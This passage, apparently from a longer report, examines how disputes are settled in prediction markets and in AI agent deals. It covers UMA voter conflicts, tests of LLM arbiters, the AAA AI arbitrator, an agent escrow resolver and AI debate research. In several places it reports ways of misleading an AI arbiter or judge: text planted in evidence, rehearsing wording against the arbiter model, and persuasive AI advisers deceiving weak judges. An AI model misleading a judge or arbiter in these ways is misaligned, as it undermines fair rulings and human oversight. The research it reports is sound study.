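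Another bet, with $237 million at issue, was on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit by the end of June 2025. UMA's voters ruled that he had not, although several news outlets had called one of his outfits a suit. This dispute resembles the one over the dataset because everybody could see what he was wearing but disagreed about what to call it.

*Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes an even larger bet, held up in June 2026 by a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as a "permanent" peace deal. Around the same time, another dispute concerned whether Israel's truce with the Lebanese government counted as a cease-fire between Israel and Hezbollah. According to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*, 87% of UMA's votes were in favor of counting it. A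 bettor who lost money complained to token holders, without success.

The 87% vote is weak evidence that the ruling was right. Almost everyone may have read the terms the same way, or voters may have seen which side was winning and joined it. A panel that had to give reasons would at least have explained why the Lebanese government's agreement counted, which could have helped the next person to write such a bet make the terms clearer.

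Better wording would prevent some of these disputes. Kalshi, a rival prediction market, told Barron's that it tries to write contracts that cover every possible event. It makes all final decisions itself, which avoids anonymous voters but requires bettors to trust the company. A veteran trader known as Domer told Barron's that neither firm had got the process right.

### When the explanation comes after the bets

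Polymarket traders bet $85 million on whether Strategy, a company known for holding bitcoin, would sell any by the end of May 2026. Strategy sold some before the deadline but announced the sale after it had passed. On June 1, Polymarket published a clarification of the rules, and UMA's voters then upheld "No". One trader lost $500,000, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*.

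The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* quotes Galaxy Research, a crypto research group, on the dispute. Under the original rules, the outcome depended on whether a sale happened, while the clarification required confirmation of it. Galaxy wanted the criteria fixed when betting opens. There is a practical reason to require confirmation by the deadline, because a secret sale could otherwise come to light months after the market had paid out. But bettors needed to know about that requirement before they bought shares.

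By July 2026, traders had sued Polymarket over the ruling. *Strange Judges* notes that the company's terms of use say it "is not responsible for any disputes related to the resolution of any Contracts". The lawsuit may test how well that wording protects Polymarket when the company has published a clarification that affected the vote.

A $12 million bet on whether President Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026 shows how strongly a clarification can affect voters. Devor (2026) reports in *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, an investigation for Barron's, that Trump said he had spoken to Xi, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. A voter with about 10% of the vote then announced support for "Yes" on Discord, and the odds of "Yes" climbed as high as 96.5%. After Polymarket clarified that there was no consensus of credible reporting,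 dozens of voters switched and "No" won.

The voters who switched may have found Polymarket's reasoning convincing. But voters who only wanted to match the majority would have switched too, because they would expect others to follow the company's public statement. In cases like this, Polymarket can strongly influence the result even though the voters are formally responsible for it.

UMA's voters don't always agree with Polymarket. In 2024 they ruled that the evidence did not show that Trump's son Barron had helped create a crypto token called DJT. Polymarket publicly rejected the ruling and refunded traders. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told DL News that the question was ambiguous and the voters had "acted honestly". UMA itself doesn't provide refunds, so the traders got theirs only because Polymarket chose to pay.

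### Voters with money on the answer

In May 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an analysis of who votes in these disputes, by Osipovich and Kessler (2026), in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*. The Defiant (2026) summarises the main findings:

- At least 60% of active UMA voters had links to live Polymarket accounts.
- In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the answer.
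- In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes.

Barron's found conflicts of interest much more often than the Journal did. In a random sample of 50 disputed bets from a four-month period, 36 (72%) had at least one voter with money on the answer, while the Journal's figure was about 20%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since the sample's margin of error is roughly 12 percentage points. The two analyses may have covered different periods or used different methods to match wallets to Polymarket accounts.

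Barron's found that in all 36 cases, the conflicted voters had voted the way they had bet. The bets may have influenced their votes, but an honest person who thinks the answer is "Yes" would also bet on "Yes" and vote for it. A better test would compare how people with and without bets voted on the same question. If both groups split in the same way, the bets probably made little difference.

Bettors have more reason to study the evidence than voters who risk only a small penalty and might just copy the largest holder's vote. That is an argument for letting bettors vote, but their research is likely to focus on reasons why their bet should pay.

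Polymarket told Barron's that voters have a strong incentive to be accurate whatever bets they hold, because UMA penalises incorrect votes. Whether this is true depends on the size of the penalty relative to the bet. Suppose a voter has $5,000 at stake on "Yes" and would lose $10 for voting with the minority. If the voter thinks there is more than a 1 in 500 chance that this vote will decide the result, voting "Yes" is profitable on average, even when "No" is clearly correct and likely to win. Because the penalty is for disagreeing with the majority, it deters people from voting "No" if enough voters have bet on "Yes".

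Lambur, however, told Barron's that the conflicted votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". If so, the conflicts did little direct harm in those cases, but a large holder can still affect a result indirectly by persuading others on Discord before the votes are counted. Lambur had earlier told DL News that people with large positions in ambiguous markets are "generally treated with suspicion". That is less reliable than disqualifying them, which UMA would struggle to do because bettors could vote from a different wallet.

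### How often does a bet reach a vote?

According to Polymarket, only 0.21% of its markets led to a UMA vote in the year to May 2026. Some sources say that 1.5% of proposals are disputed. Both figures can be true, because a first dispute leads to a new proposal, not a vote.

Suppose someone challenges the first proposal in 13 of 1,000 markets. Each of the 13 then needs a second proposal, which brings the total to 1,013 proposals. If people also challenge two of the second proposals, they have challenged 15 of 1,013 proposals, or 1.5%, but only two of the 1,000 markets, or 0.2%, go to a vote.

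Each market counts equally in both percentages, whether it is the $345 million Iran bet or a bet worth a few hundred dollars. The number of disputes is growing. Barron's counted 354 UMA votes on Polymarket questions in March 2026, more than triple the number a year earlier. By the time of the Strategy dispute, Polymarket had recorded more than 1,150 disputed markets in 2026, already more than in all of 2025.

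Most votes don't produce a yes-or-no answer. Liu, Yang and colleagues collected 3,323 UMA voting records from before June 2026:

| Final decision | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | 1,792 | 53.9% |
| Yes | 823 | 24.8% |
| No | 640 | 19.3% |
| Unknown | 68 | 2.0% |

"Too early" means the voters considered the proposed answer premature, even if it might later prove right. Many of these votes probably required little judgment. If a bet runs until June 30 and somebody proposes "No" on June 20, a program could reject the proposal by checking the date. A premature "Yes" is harder to catch, because someone has to check whether the event has happened. In the Ukraine case, the voters should have answered "too early" but didn't.

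### Would better selection and pay help?

The disputes over Ukraine's minerals and Zelenskyy's suit call for different remedies. Any careful person could have seen that there was no minerals deal, so different voters or different incentives should have produced the right answer. Careful people disagreed about the suit, so independent voters would have removed the suspicion of self-interest, but either ruling would still have angered many bettors.

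Random selection, as in Kleros, makes it harder for the same few wallets to decide every dispute. It doesn't remove conflicts of interest, because Kleros has nobody to screen out jurors with a stake in the case. *Decentralized justice* discusses a register that would give each person one vote and in which duplicate entries could be challenged. This would make voting power less concentrated, but a registered person could still have bet on the outcome or have a friend involved in the case.

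A register would also address a problem specific to disputes between agents. Neither Kleros nor UMA requires voters to prove that they are human. An AI agent with some tokens could serve as a juror, and a company with thousands of agents could stake tokens through many of them. Parties that choose such a court because they want human judges can't be sure they will get them.

Liu, Yang and colleagues propose a system that would keep the voting but add a trusted reviewer. Before each vote, the system would check that the voters had enough money at risk to make cheating unprofitable. Anyone who thought the result was wrong could post a bond and ask for a review, and voters whom the reviewer found to be wrong would lose their stake. Under this system, bettors in the Ukraine case could have asked for a review.

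The proposal also pays voters for the work of checking. Liu, Yang and colleagues simulated these payments with past Polymarket disputes, leaving out the 24 that were too large for the available stake. Rewards of $120 or less were enough for 99% of the disputes when checking took a person about five minutes, valued at $1. That limit rose to about $480 when checking took 20 minutes, valued at $4.

Smaller disputes would cost less because they need less money at stake. By the same formula, a dispute over $40 would need about $62 in stakes, which one voter could provide for a reward of roughly $4. That reward is affordable for the dataset dispute, but a single judge would replace the crowd, and a review would cost extra. The vote also wouldn't help much with "usable". Liu, Yang and colleagues assume that each question has a correct answer, and acknowledge that penalties for wrong votes make little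 sense when there isn't one.

Paying voters a flat fee would remove their reason to predict the majority. They could say what they thought, and their disagreements would show which cases were unclear. But they could also collect the fee without reading the case, so somebody would have to check their work. Kleros and UMA pay voters for agreeing with one another largely to avoid relying on a supervisor.

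## How well do AI arbiters decide disputes?

An AI model can read a case for much less than the $3 to $5 a careful juror would need. UMA already has one, OOTruthBot. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that it answers questions about bets for roughly half a cent each. At that price, even a buyer who lost 30 cents could afford a hearing. It is less clear how often the ruling would be right. Kota gives OOTruthBot's accuracy as about 90% in one place and 78% in another. Most of the better evidence also comes from prediction markets, because they have thousands of questions with recorded answers.

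Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket bets that had since reached a final result. The models could search the web, but the researchers told them to use only information from before the final decision. Each model answered three times, and its most common answer counted.

| Model | Agreed with the final result | Gave the same answer all three times |
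|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The top three are too close to rank on 259 bets. The last column matters for appeals because, with GPT-4o as the arbiter, asking again could have produced a different answer in more than a third of the bets, so a loser would have had good reason to keep asking.

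### Why agreement is not accuracy

These percentages measure agreement with the recorded result, which may itself be wrong. In the bet on a Ukrainian mineral deal, for example, a model that read the evidence correctly would have been marked wrong. If the recorded result was wrong in 5% of the 259 bets, DeepSeek's real accuracy could be as low as 85%, if it matched every wrong result, or as high as 95%, if it matched none of them. A bet like the one on Zelenskyy's suit may have no correct answer to compare with.

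Human arbiters also disagree with one another. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that helps human judges analyse disputes, gives the example of an Indian truck owner whose insurer refused to pay for a theft. One consumer commission told the owner to go to a civil court, a second ordered the insurer to pay, and a third upheld that order. A model that sided with the owner would have been wrong if judged against the first decision and right if judged against the other two. Wen and colleagues did not have independent people judge the same bets, so their results can't show whether two careful humans would agree more or less than 90% of the time.

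Many of the 259 bets may never have reached UMA's voters. The sample includes any settled bet with at least one challenge, and a first challenge doesn't trigger a vote. In the history that Wen and colleagues give as typical, a bet is challenged once, receives a second proposal and settles without a vote. Such bets are probably easier to decide than those challenged twice, since nobody objected to the second answer.

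The models may also have found the answers online. The only safeguard was a prompt telling them to ignore later pages, so the search engine could still have returned a news story about the ruling. Wen and colleagues report no test for such leaks. If the models had looked up the results, agreement might have been closer to 100%, and the version of GPT-4o designed for searching would be unlikely to have come last. This is weak evidence against a large leak, but a smaller one could still have added several points to the agreement rate.

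Even with a strict date limit, a model could still find the market price. Traders keep buying and selling shares in the outcome while UMA's voters decide, so the price reflects the ruling traders expect. By following it, a model could agree with UMA most of the time without understanding the case. A better test would block both later pages and market prices, then compare the results with those from an open search.

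Wen and colleagues also asked four models to predict, from a bet's rules and dates alone, whether it would lead to a dispute. Half of the 1,098 bets in this test had led to one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 57%. GPT-4o was right only 40% of the time, which is too far below 50% to be chance.

This complicates the researchers' conclusion that the text gives only weak signals and that disputes come mainly from outside events. The rules of disputed bets must have differed from the others, even if GPT-4o drew the wrong conclusion from the difference. Still, wording can't explain every dispute, because someone can propose an answer too early on a clearly worded bet. A marketplace for agents' deals couldn't have relied on these models to spot a phrase like "all usable columns kept" and ask for a clearer one before the buyer paid.

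### Do three models decide better than one?

Kota tested whether a panel of models would do better than a single model on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market that settles its own bets. The questions were not selected for being disputed, so they should have been easier than Wen and colleagues' sample. Always answering "No" would have been right 59% of the time.

The panel consisted of DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and an OpenAI model, named as GPT-5 Nano in Kota's text and GPT-4o in the results tables. All three received the same search results, dated no later than one day after the bet's resolution date. The search itself enforced this limit, which made it stricter than an instruction in a prompt. An arbiter needs reports from after the event, but some of them could also have mentioned how Kalshi settled the bet.

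On their own, the models were right 81% to 82% of the time. A simple majority vote scored 82.93%, and a vote weighted by each model's reported confidence scored 83.43%. The weighted vote used three models and produced only about 12 more correct answers than DeepSeek alone.

Three independent judges should do much better. If each is right 82% of the time, at least two will be right with a probability of:

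0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 ≈ 91%

The panel fell short because its models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 19%.

In one of Kota's examples, the question was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 before January 2026. It did, but the search returned only old forecasts. All three models answered "No", treating the lack of later reports as evidence that it had not. In another example, the sources pointed to roughly $825 billion in cuts to Medicaid, above the bet's threshold of $800 billion. All three again answered "No", because no source confirmed that the bill containing the cuts had become law.

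An arbiter with this habit would favour whichever side benefits from a gap in the record. If the consultancy had to prove that the original inspection data contained comments, and the seller had deleted its copy, three models might all rule for the seller, and adding a fourth wouldn't necessarily help.

Another error, closer to the argument over "usable", involved a question about whether the word "Star" appeared in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album. One model misread the question as being about a performer named Star and answered "No". The other two read it correctly but failed to find the word, so the panel unanimously gave the wrong answer.

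Accuracy also varied by subject. The weighted vote was right on 93% of sports questions but only 66% of those about cryptocurrency and 58% of those about companies. Chainlink Labs, which develops oracles, had found a similar pattern when it tested a single model on 1,660 Polymarket bets. Kota reports that the model scored 99.7% on sports and about 84% on politics. Many websites publish the final score of a match, but a private sale of a dataset gets no press coverage. The arbiter of that sale would have the file, though, and could count the blank comments without searching.

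### Did debate make the models worse?

Kota also let the models read one another's reasoning and change their answers. They then scored about 76%, worse than any of the models alone. Kota attributes the low score to confident but mistaken models persuading others to abandon correct answers.

Kota's own counts don't support that explanation. The models changed only 88 of their 3,567 answers after reading the others' arguments. Of those, 45 went from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two. Yet the three models together gave about 220 more wrong answers than they had when working alone. Nearly all of the extra errors must therefore have arisen before the debate, perhaps from a difference in the prompts or a fault in that run. The experiment shows that debate didn't help, but not that it does much harm.

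### When confident agreement is a good sign

Kota's most useful result is that the panel's votes and confidence show which rulings to trust. "High" confidence here means the models' average confidence was above 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Vote | High confidence | Lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 97.87% right (563 questions) | 75.42% right (415 questions) |
| Two against one | 56.52% right (46 questions) | 58.18% right (165 questions) |

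A system could let the models settle the 563 questions (47%) in the top left cell and send the rest to people. The models would get about 12 of those 563 wrong. Agreement alone is a much less reliable guide. The models unanimously chose the wrong answer on more than half of the roughly 200 questions that the simple majority got wrong, so calling in a human only when the models disagreed would miss most of the errors.

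The 97.87% figure may not hold in real disputes. Confident agreement is probably most common on easy questions, which people seldom contest. Two agents arguing over a missing column have already failed to settle, and each has written the best argument it can, whereas Kota's models faced no opposing parties. Kota set the cutoff for high confidence at the median rather than tuning it to get a good result, but the cutoff still needs testing on new questions.

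Newer models have surpassed all of those in both studies. There seems to be no published test of this kind on models from late 2026, which might well make fewer mistakes with dates and missing evidence. It is harder to predict whether they would handle vague wording better, because people don't agree on the right answers either. In Stanford Law School's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem*, the law professor Daniel Ho points out more broadly how little anyone knows about what kinds of mistakes legal AI systems make and how likely those mistakes are.

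### AI models against professional judges

Another way to evaluate an AI arbiter is to give it a case that professional judges have already decided in an experiment. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) did this with GPT-4o and an experiment involving 31 US federal judges. The case was a simulated appeal over international war crimes. Its versions differed in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent or conflicted with it. Comparing the four combinations shows how much each factor changes the outcome.

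Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Human judges were more easily swayed by legally irrelevant factors, according to a Washington Post article reproduced in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*. The article notes that this could show either that human judges are fallible or that they are wiser than the model.

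The right reading depends on what the parties want from a judge. A company with a million small contracts may want the same words to produce the same result every time, while someone who made an honest mistake may want a judge who notices the mistake. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner remained sceptical in an April 2026 lecture about replacing human judges any time soon.

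Later experiments with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found a similar rigidity. The models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to do justice, whereas lawyers and laypeople tried to balance the two. The models were also much more consistent than people, which helps when a rule is good but makes things worse when it is bad, because every case gets the same bad result.

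These findings apply only loosely to the dispute over the $40 dataset. There is no precedent on whether a half-empty column is "usable", and neither business is especially sympathetic. But the outcome could depend on the arbiter's instructions. An arbiter told to enforce the literal description might give the buyer a full refund, while one told to be fair might let the seller keep most of the money. It would help the parties to agree on both the arbiter and the instructions before the sale.

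### An AI draft with a human signature

The American Arbitration Association has been more cautious. Its *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. At first, the service accepted only construction disputes between two parties who were willing to have the case decided on documents, without a hearing. Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) reported that the association had trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards.

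The service now takes commercial cases as well. Both sides have to agree to use it, and otherwise the case goes through ordinary arbitration. American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* sets out the steps:

1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal sources.
2. The AI summarises these, and each party checks the summary of its own material.
3. The AI writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of issues. The parties can comment on it for the human arbitrator.
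4. The AI prepares summaries of the key issues, which the arbitrator can edit. It then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator gives feedback.
5. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it as needed, signs it and issues it.

The parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or the draft award, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it unchanged. The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA AI Arbitrator* stresses that the human remains responsible for the award, but an arbitrator can be responsible for an award without having read the draft closely. It would help to know how often arbitrators reverse the AI's proposed result. A rate near zero could mean that the drafts are excellent or that the arbitrators are deferring to them. To tell which, the association would also need to have some arbitrators decide the same cases without seeing a draft.

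The association advertises savings of 35% to 45% in cost and 20% to 25% in time. These are its own figures, and they come from very little use. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the service had not issued any awards by March 2026, partly because both parties have to consent. *International Arbitration*, by the law firm Akin, reports the association's projection that a small case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. The midpoints imply a time saving of about 44%, nearly twice what the association advertises, and neither figure measures whether the awards are right.

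As of July 2026, the service handled only claims for money and offered no binding arbitration in California, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes*. The notes also list known faults. The system may wrongly show that the claimant submitted no position statement, or fail to produce its analysis of the key issues. The association asks users who notice such a fault to contact it so that it can confirm the arbitrator has everything.

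A human arbitrator can easily spot that a whole statement is missing, but it is harder to notice that a well-written summary has left out one sentence, such as the buyer's remark that it needed the inspectors' comments. The parties' right to check the summaries is a sensible protection, because they know what they meant to argue. Quinn Emanuel also questions how the AI will assess whether a witness is credible. That matters less while the service is limited to documents, and it may matter less still for agents' deals, where the main evidence is logs.

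Even with a 45% saving, this kind of arbitration is much too expensive for the disputes in the dataset. If a human panelist's fee were $1,500, as in a domain-name case, the saving would reduce it to $825. The service is better suited to disputes like the one over the MRI scanner, where the sum at stake could pay for a person's time.

### An escrow that rules within minutes

For small deals, some developers have removed the human from all but a few cases. Abba Baba (2026), a company that provides escrow for deals between agents, describes a resolver that works as follows:

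1. The buyer's agent opens a dispute, which freezes the money in escrow.
2. Five seconds later, a program starts to evaluate the case, using whatever evidence the two agents have sent.
3. If there was no delivery, or if the recorded hashes match and the delivery was on time, the program rules immediately.
4. If the two sides disagree about quality, or their evidence conflicts, the program asks Claude Haiku, a small and cheap AI model, to recommend a result.
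5. The escrow refunds the buyer, pays the seller or divides the money between them.

A human administrator decides only if the model is unavailable or not confident enough. The loser drops three points on a public reputation score, which limits the size of its future deals.

The vendor Abba Baba says it allows five minutes by default for a whole dispute, though users can extend this to 72 hours or more. It gives no accuracy figure, and the smart contracts it lists are on a test network. It previously used panels of five agents who voted over 48 hours, but dropped them because they were slow and open to collusion. It says the panels' results were no better than a single AI verdict, but offers no data on either.

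The test for clear cases is also puzzling. It compares a hash representing what the seller delivered with one representing the agreed specification. A dataset and a one-line description of it are different texts, so their hashes would never match. If the seller's software submitted a hash of the description, the two would match, but this would prove only that the seller knew what the buyer had ordered. A program that paid the seller on that basis would pay for an empty file as well as a perfect one.

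The dispute over the missing comments would probably go to Claude Haiku. If the agents had encrypted the file, the platform couldn't read it, and the model might have to rule based on the two sides' descriptions. Unlike *ERC-8183*, this escrow could at least divide the $40. But if the model was confident and wrong, the case would never reach the administrator. Kota's panel was sometimes unanimously and confidently wrong, and a single model has no other models to disagree with it.

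*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) shows that one side can also sway an AI arbiter by planting text in its evidence.

### When the arbiter and one side run on the same model

Suppose the seller's agent and the arbiter are copies of the same AI model. The seller's agent removed the comments because it took "usable" to mean "mostly filled in". The arbiter may well find this interpretation natural, since it would probably have made the same choice. The buyer is then less likely to get a fair hearing, even though no one has bribed the arbiter and it may not know which model wrote the seller's messages.

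No one seems to have published a measurement of whether AI arbiters favor the side that shares their model in disputes between agents. Researchers could measure this bias fairly easily by having two models play buyer and seller in a few hundred disputes, swapping their roles, and letting each model judge every case. The bias would be real if each arbiter ruled more often for the side that shared its model, whichever role that side had. Swapping the roles matters because a model might just be good at arguing for sellers.

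Kota's results suggest that choosing an arbiter from another company removes only part of the problem. DeepSeek and Llama come from different companies but still shared most of their errors. A panel of three different models would prevent one side from having a copy of itself as the only judge, but it would not help a buyer if all three models judged the buyer's reading of "usable" to be strange.

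A model can also favour one side without sharing its origins. In the Diagon market, buyers built on GLM underpaid for adequate work far more often than those built on GPT. An arbiter with GLM's standards might be hard on every seller. Rizner argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that choosing a model amounts to choosing among philosophies of contract. For example, one tradition treats a contract as a promise that people ought to keep, and another as an option to perform or pay damages. Rizner suggests that parties who expect an AI to help decide their disputes should consider naming a "model of record" in advance.

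Naming the model in advance would stop either side from choosing one that favors it after the deal goes wrong. It could also prevent some disputes, because the agents could ask the model before paying whether "all usable columns" includes one that is half empty, and rewrite the description if they didn't like the answer. They would need to name the exact version and prompt, plus a replacement in case the developer withdrew that version before the dispute arose.

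The drawback is that anyone could practise on the arbiter. A seller with thousands of similar deals could try different descriptions until it found one that sounded generous to buyers but that the model interpreted in the seller's favour. A buyer making a single purchase would have little reason to do the same. The American Arbitration Association already sells a way to rehearse, the Resolution Simulator, launched in March 2026 (American Arbitration Association, 2026). One party to a construction dispute submits its side and receives a simulated decision based on the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator. This may persuade people with weak cases to settle, but a large contractor could also use it to learn which arguments work.

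A human arbiter is harder to rehearse against and is not a copy of either agent. But if the human works mainly from AI summaries, the summaries can reintroduce the bias. Suppose the model that summarises the dataset dispute also wrote the seller's submissions. It might describe the comments as "a largely blank column" and omit that the filled half contained the inspectors' findings. The buyer could correct this if it saw the summary, so it matters that parties can check everything the human will read, not just the account of their own arguments.

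## Can a human judge between agents that know more than the judge does?

A human arbiter who distrusts an AI summary can read the evidence itself, but may not understand it. The $40 dataset is an easy case because anyone can open the file and see that the comments are missing. Suppose the consultancy then places a larger order, for two million inspection records from forty cities. The seller's agent merges records that it thinks describe the same restaurant under different names, and the buyer's agent says that thousands of the merges are wrong. The log of this work might run to thousands of pages, and both agents might defend their positions with statistics that the arbiter can't follow.

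### When is judging easier than doing?

The arbiter doesn't have to repeat the work to judge it. Merging the records correctly might take a person years, but if the buyer's agent points to one bad merge, the arbiter can look up the two addresses in a few minutes. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) write in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that using weaker judges to check stronger AI systems relies on the assumption that people can recognise or criticise a correct answer more easily than they can produce one.

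Two opposing agents can also narrow a large disagreement to a small one. The seller's agent says the whole file is sound. The buyer's agent disputes the Chicago records and names a row that merges two restaurants on different streets. The arbiter only has to check that row. If the contract allows some errors, one bad row isn't enough to decide the dispute, but a random sample might be. For example, if the limit is 1% and the arbiter finds 10 wrong merges in a random sample of 200, the file almost certainly exceeds the limit.

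Suppose instead that the consultancy had ordered a forecast of which restaurants will fail their next inspection, and that it complained about the method before any inspections happened. The arbiter couldn't settle this by checking a single row. To find out whether the forecast is good, the arbiter might have to make another one, which is the job the consultancy hired an agent to do. Waiting for the inspections would make judging easy again, but the money would have to stay in escrow for months.

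### Two advocates or one?

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. The proposal relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a debater with the wrong answer will keep making claims that its opponent can refute.

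Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. They assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would be right 50% of the time.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate and consultancy with 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. The debaters had the full text and could reveal short quotes, which the software marked as genuine. In some sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants. Khan and colleagues later used questions from the same collection, with 21 human judges and a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one an AI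 model rated most persuasive.

| Who argued | Judges given only the question | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | Not tested | 84% right | 74% right |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | Not tested | 78% right | 80% right |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% right | 88% right | 78% right |

Debate was also efficient. In the debates between people, the judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average. Earlier experiments with one or two rounds of debate found no benefit, but their judges could skim the story, so may have relied less on the debaters.

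GPT-4's debates helped judges no more than its consultancies did, probably because it was bad at lying. When it argued alone for the wrong answer, judges were wrong 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants in the same position. A single adviser is therefore safest when it is bad at deceiving people. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern with AI judges, whose accuracy fell in consultancies and rose in debates as the AI advisers became more persuasive.

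Much of this success depended on the verified quotes. When Khan and colleagues removed them, AI judges did worse, because the side with the wrong answer could invent a story to support it. Signed mandates and hashed files are the equivalent in disputes between agents, provided the signed record covers the point in dispute. Human judges who could question the debaters after each round were no more accurate than those who only read a finished transcript, which suggests that small disputes may not need a live hearing.

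The judges in these experiments lacked only access to a text, which they could have understood. Judges who lack a skill may be harder to help, and there is less evidence about them. One New York University project asked people with no programming experience to work out what a piece of code would produce, with AI models debating or advising them. The researchers dropped the project in that form after two pilots, according to *nyu code debates update postmortem*.

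### What happens when judges already have an opinion?

An arbiter may well have views about sellers, AI agents or what "cleaned" means, whereas people seldom have views about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people disagree strongly, asking 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates between two copies of GPT-4o, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

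In 140 of the consultancy sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the judge's only adviser argued for the wrong one. The judge ended with the right answer in only 49.3% of them. An arbiter who hears only from the seller's agent because the buyer's agent missed a deadline is in much the same position.

The latest experiment with human judges is less encouraging than its title suggests. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments about little-known developments in science and technology. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

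The judges had two options, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Based on the percentages, about 92 people judged these debates, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A group that starts at 41% would also rise towards 50% if the debate confused people into guessing. The increase is statistically significant, but it doesn't show that these judges became reliable.

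Weaker AI models did better than the people even without a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before reading the arguments and 79% afterwards, though the drop could be due to chance. The comparison is unfair to the human judges because the researchers deliberately included many with false beliefs. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a human judge is the safer choice on technical questions.

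Debate may help only if the judge has some minimum ability. In the post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested AI judges on code, logic and mathematics, and found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain capability level. They reported in an earlier version of the post that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and that removing the later rebuttals changed almost nothing. If human judges are similar, a small claim might need only one good objection rather than a long exchange.

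The gap between judges and agents could also widen. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four ways to oversee a stronger AI system. Debate had the highest success rate, but all four methods succeeded less often as the stronger system improved.

### Do judges know when they are wrong?

An arbiter who can't follow the arguments could at least pass the case on. Passing on uncertain cases would have worked well in Khan and colleagues' debates, where judges were at least 75% confident in about two-thirds of their rulings, and 94% of those rulings were right. Confidence was less informative in Carro and colleagues' study, where 74% of judgments made with at least 75% confidence after a debate were right, compared with 61% of all judgments.

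A judge's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy when one side knows how to manipulate the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 297 people judged debates designed to exploit a cognitive bias. The 86 most confident judges were right less than half the time. Debating experience did not improve accuracy, and judges familiar with the bias fell for it just as often. An escalation rule that sends only uncertain cases to a more expensive arbiter would miss the errors of confident judges.

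A debater can manipulate a judge with true statements. Calling the missing column "half blank" is accurate but favours the seller. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that even if rules keep every statement accurate, they don't control how the judge interprets the evidence. The warning also applies to more theoretical work, such as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which designs debate rules with mathematical guarantees for judges who can't check an AI system's full output. Even when the verdict is guaranteed to be correct, the debaters can still shape what else the judge believes.

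Using several judges helps if they vote separately. Carro and colleagues regrouped their human judgments into small panels and gave more confident judges more weight. The panels' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest result in the experiment. Letting people discuss the case after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Khan and colleagues reached up to 98% accuracy by pooling six judgments on the same question, but six people would have to read every case.

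### How is a commercial dispute different?

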